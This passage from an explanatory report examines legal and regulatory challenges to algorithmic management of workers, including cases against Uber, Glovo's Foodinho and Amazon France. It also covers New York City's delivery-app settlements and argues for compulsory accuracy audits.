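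The foundation sent Uber a formal demand in November 2025 and started a collective action in Amsterdam in September 2026. At the time of the demand, *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025), an invitation from the European Trade Union Confederation, estimated that 100,000 drivers might be affected in Britain alone. OECD's *Uber Drivers Sue Over Harmful Algorithmic Pay System* (2026) puts the number of drivers at over 240,000 in seven countries. The foundation alleges that software alone sets pay and allocates work, and that Uber unlawfully trained it on drivers' past data. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026). Unlike separate data requests, the collective action could compensate drivers who never requested their data, if the foundation wins.

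### Glovo's riders in Italy

Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million in 2021. Foodinho had about 19,000 riders and used software to score them and allocate work. The authority found that the company had not properly explained the system or ensured that its results were accurate. It ordered Foodinho to check its data, let riders contest decisions and prevent unfair use of customer ratings. Having a person sign off on each decision would not have satisfied these orders, because they also covered the data and the rating system.

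In October 2022 Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old Glovo rider, died in a road accident in Florence. The next day, the company sent an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. The authority opened another investigation and in November 2024 fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully handling the data of more than 35,000 riders. This time it ordered the company to rewrite its deactivation messages and banned it from using riders' facial data for identity checks.

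Three years after the first order, the authority still found serious faults in how the company managed riders. Foodinho may have fixed some of the original problems, but the number of riders at risk had nearly doubled in that time, and the riders received no money from the fines.

### Amazon's scanners in France

Workers in Amazon's French warehouses carry scanners that record each item they handle. After press reports and complaints from employees, the French regulator, CNIL, inspected two warehouses in November 2019. In December 2023 it fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, as CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains. It objected to three indicators:

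- an alert when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one;
- a record of any gap of ten minutes or more between scans;
- a record of gaps between one and ten minutes.

CNIL also thought it excessive to keep every worker's detailed data for 31 days. It said weekly totals would be enough to assess and train people.

Amazon rejected the findings but told AFP that it would turn off the speed alert and raise the threshold for idle time from 10 to 30 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon's French Warehouses Fined Over Employee Surveillance*. But Pi and colleagues say Amazon continued the contested practices while it appealed, so it is unclear how much changed in the warehouses.

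In December 2025 France's highest administrative court ruled that all three indicators were lawful and cut Amazon's fine to €15 million. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports the court's reasoning that the speed alert was meant to catch storage errors and did not force anyone to work at a set speed. The idle-time record ignored pauses of under ten minutes, and the third indicator covered only the periods around scheduled breaks. But Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep all the indicators for 31 days.

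After six years, the lasting legal result for several thousand workers was a limit on data storage. The limit protects them from managers who search a month of records for small pauses, but the case was about privacy, not accuracy. It therefore doesn't help a worker whose scanner lost its connection and wrongly recorded 20 idle minutes.

It could even make that error harder to prove. If Amazon keeps only a weekly total, a worker warned three weeks later cannot show which 20 minutes were wrong. The court considered purposes such as planning and evaluation, so it did not settle how long a company may keep data for disputes. A sensible arrangement would remove the details from managers' screens after a few days but keep a locked copy that the worker or her union can open if she is disciplined.

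### The complaint behind Uber's fines

In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to CNIL about Uber on behalf of 171 French drivers. The complaint led to the €10 million fine for poor transparency, a €290 million fine for sending drivers' data to the United States, and then the Dutch authority's €825 million fine for automated deactivations. Few individual appeals could lead to penalties on this scale, which total more than €1.1 billion.

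It also took six years, and the authority has not published how many drivers lost their accounts. Uber has stopped the conduct, but the fine does not compensate drivers wrongly deactivated in 2018 for their lost earnings. Uber is contesting all three penalties. It called the latest disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Companies often succeed in such challenges, at least in part. An analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or was still in dispute.

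### New York City's compulsory reports

New York City requires delivery apps to report monthly on pay and trips. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection compared these reports with workers' records and testimony, according to The Polis Project's *Mamdani Holds Food Delivery Apps Accountable, and Plans More for Consumer Protection*. The department found that Uber Eats had not paid couriers properly for time spent on cancelled trips, even when the cancellation was not their fault.

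Under the settlement, Uber Eats will pay $3.15 million to more than 48,000 workers, an average of about $65 each, and $350,000 in penalties and fees, according to BK Reader's *3 NYC Delivery App Companies to Pay Workers Backpay*. Uber also agreed to reinstate couriers whom it had wrongly deactivated between December 2023 and September 2024. Up to 10,000 will have the chance to get their jobs back, according to Levine (2026), *DCWP Commissioner Levine Delivers Remarks Announcing Settlements with Uber, Fantuan, and HungryPanda*. The number who return could be much lower, because some will have found other work or changed their phone number in the 16 months or more since they lost access.

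It was important to combine reports with workers' accounts, because reports can reveal something suspicious, such as a sudden rise in unpaid trips, but only a courier can explain that the restaurant was closed when she arrived. Levine told workers they were the city's "eyes and ears". In a separate case about unlawful scheduling, one worker's complaint led to payments for more than 800 workers, according to NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Secures Nearly $2M in Restitution* (2026).

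Seattle also collects deactivation records, but without published results it is hard to tell whether they have exposed any faulty rules.

### Independent accuracy audits

An audit like Baltimore's, in which outsiders recheck a random sample of a company's warnings and suspensions, could find errors that neither workers nor regulators know about. No employer seems to have published one.

The nearest workplace requirement is a New York City law, enforced since July 2023, on software used for hiring and promotion. Employers must publish an annual independent audit comparing the software's results by sex and race. The audit does not check whether the results are correct for any individual. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Lucas Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Some of the others may not have used such software,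 but outsiders could not tell which.

Better evidence comes from Missouri, where the health department released a new algorithm for deciding who qualifies for care before using it. Legal aid groups and a formal audit found systemic errors, and the state delayed the change. Pi and colleagues report that the state switched to a new algorithm by October 2024, and that fewer people lost coverage than early projections had suggested. Because the reviewers found the errors before the algorithm had cut anyone's care, there was nobody to trace or repay. An employer could do the same by running new software for a few months and letting auditors check its flags before acting on any of them.

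The table compares the cases with known results.

| Case | People covered | Time taken | Change to the system | What workers received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston teachers' lawsuit | Teachers with scores | 3 years | Limited use of scores in dismissals | Protection from such dismissals |
| Foodinho, Italy | 19,000 riders, later 35,000 | Over 3 years, with two fines | Ordered twice | Nothing from the fines |
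| Amazon, France | Several thousand | 6 years | Limit on data storage | Nothing from the fine |
| Uber deactivations, Netherlands | Not published | 6 years | Uber stopped the conduct | Nothing from the fine |
| Uber Eats, New York City | Up to 10,000 deactivated, over 48,000 underpaid | About 2 years | Not clear | Reinstatement offers and $3.15 million |

The UPS contract and workplace accuracy audits are left out because there are no results to report. Pooled data requests have exposed possible pay problems and obtained information for some drivers, but they have not yet been shown to correct a faulty system.

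### How organisations resist

Besides the denials, restrictions and slow concessions mentioned earlier, Pi and colleagues found that organisations defended the algorithm as the better choice or kept it secret. Most of their cases come from outside the workplace, but an employer could use any of these tactics.

Companies can easily deny responsibility when one supplies the software and another uses it. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued in a discrimination case that it only provided a tool and that employers made the decisions. A court rejected this argument and let the case continue. In a dispute over fleet cameras, the employer might blame the vendor. It would help a union to find out early who chose the alert threshold and who can change it.

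Secrecy and delay can continue even after people win in court. Idaho claimed that its formula for disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret. The people affected sued in 2012. They could not examine the formula properly, and argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to challenge the cuts. In 2017 the state agreed to replace the system. In March 2025 a court held the state in contempt for failing to finish, and the work was still incomplete in 2026.

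Pi and colleagues recommend basing challenges on procedural rights, as the claimants in Houston and Idaho did. This is good advice for winning a case, because it is easier for a worker to prove that nobody heard her explanation than that secret software is inaccurate. But an employer can comply with a procedural ruling by adding a hearing, without fixing or removing the faulty cameras in its vans.

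### Are employers' objections sound?

Employers say that outside scrutiny would expose trade secrets. The judge in Houston accepted that SAS could keep its methods secret, but reasoned that the district could stop using the scores to dismiss people. Auditors can also check accuracy with less information than employers sometimes imply. For example, they can test a cab camera with staged clips of phones and glasses cases without seeing its code.

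A second worry is that workers will game any rule they know about. If ten minutes without a scan raises an alert, a warehouse worker could scan something every nine minutes. This is plausible, but employers have offered little evidence of how often it happens. Amazon's thresholds have been public since January 2024, so the company could compare scanning patterns before and after. Honest workers can also be punished under secret rules, as Umair Ayyub was under Uber's ten-trip test, which he could not have known about. The worry about gaming is stronger for fraud detection, where a list of warning signs would help thieves. A company could show that list to an auditor bound by confidentiality and tell workers only what conduct is forbidden.

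Amazon defended its French scanners on safety grounds too, saying that the speed alert helped ensure that workers checked items for damage and used proper posture. Even if this is true, an alert can get a worker to slow down without going on her disciplinary record. No employer seems to have published a comparison of sites that only warn workers with sites that also punish them, though a company with dozens of warehouses could easily run one.

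An audit itself is inexpensive. Checking 400 suspensions for half an hour each would take 200 hours and cost £8,000 at £40 an hour, less than the £9,000 in earnings that one wrongly deactivated driver lost in the earlier example. If 10% of the suspensions checked were wrong, the estimated error rate would be accurate to within about three percentage points.

The errors an audit finds could cost the company far more than the audit itself. If the company had suspended 5,000 drivers and 10% of those suspensions were wrong, it might owe 500 people a total of £4.5 million. A company that commissions an audit voluntarily risks having to pay that money, while a competitor that never checks may never have to. This is the best argument for making accuracy audits compulsory.
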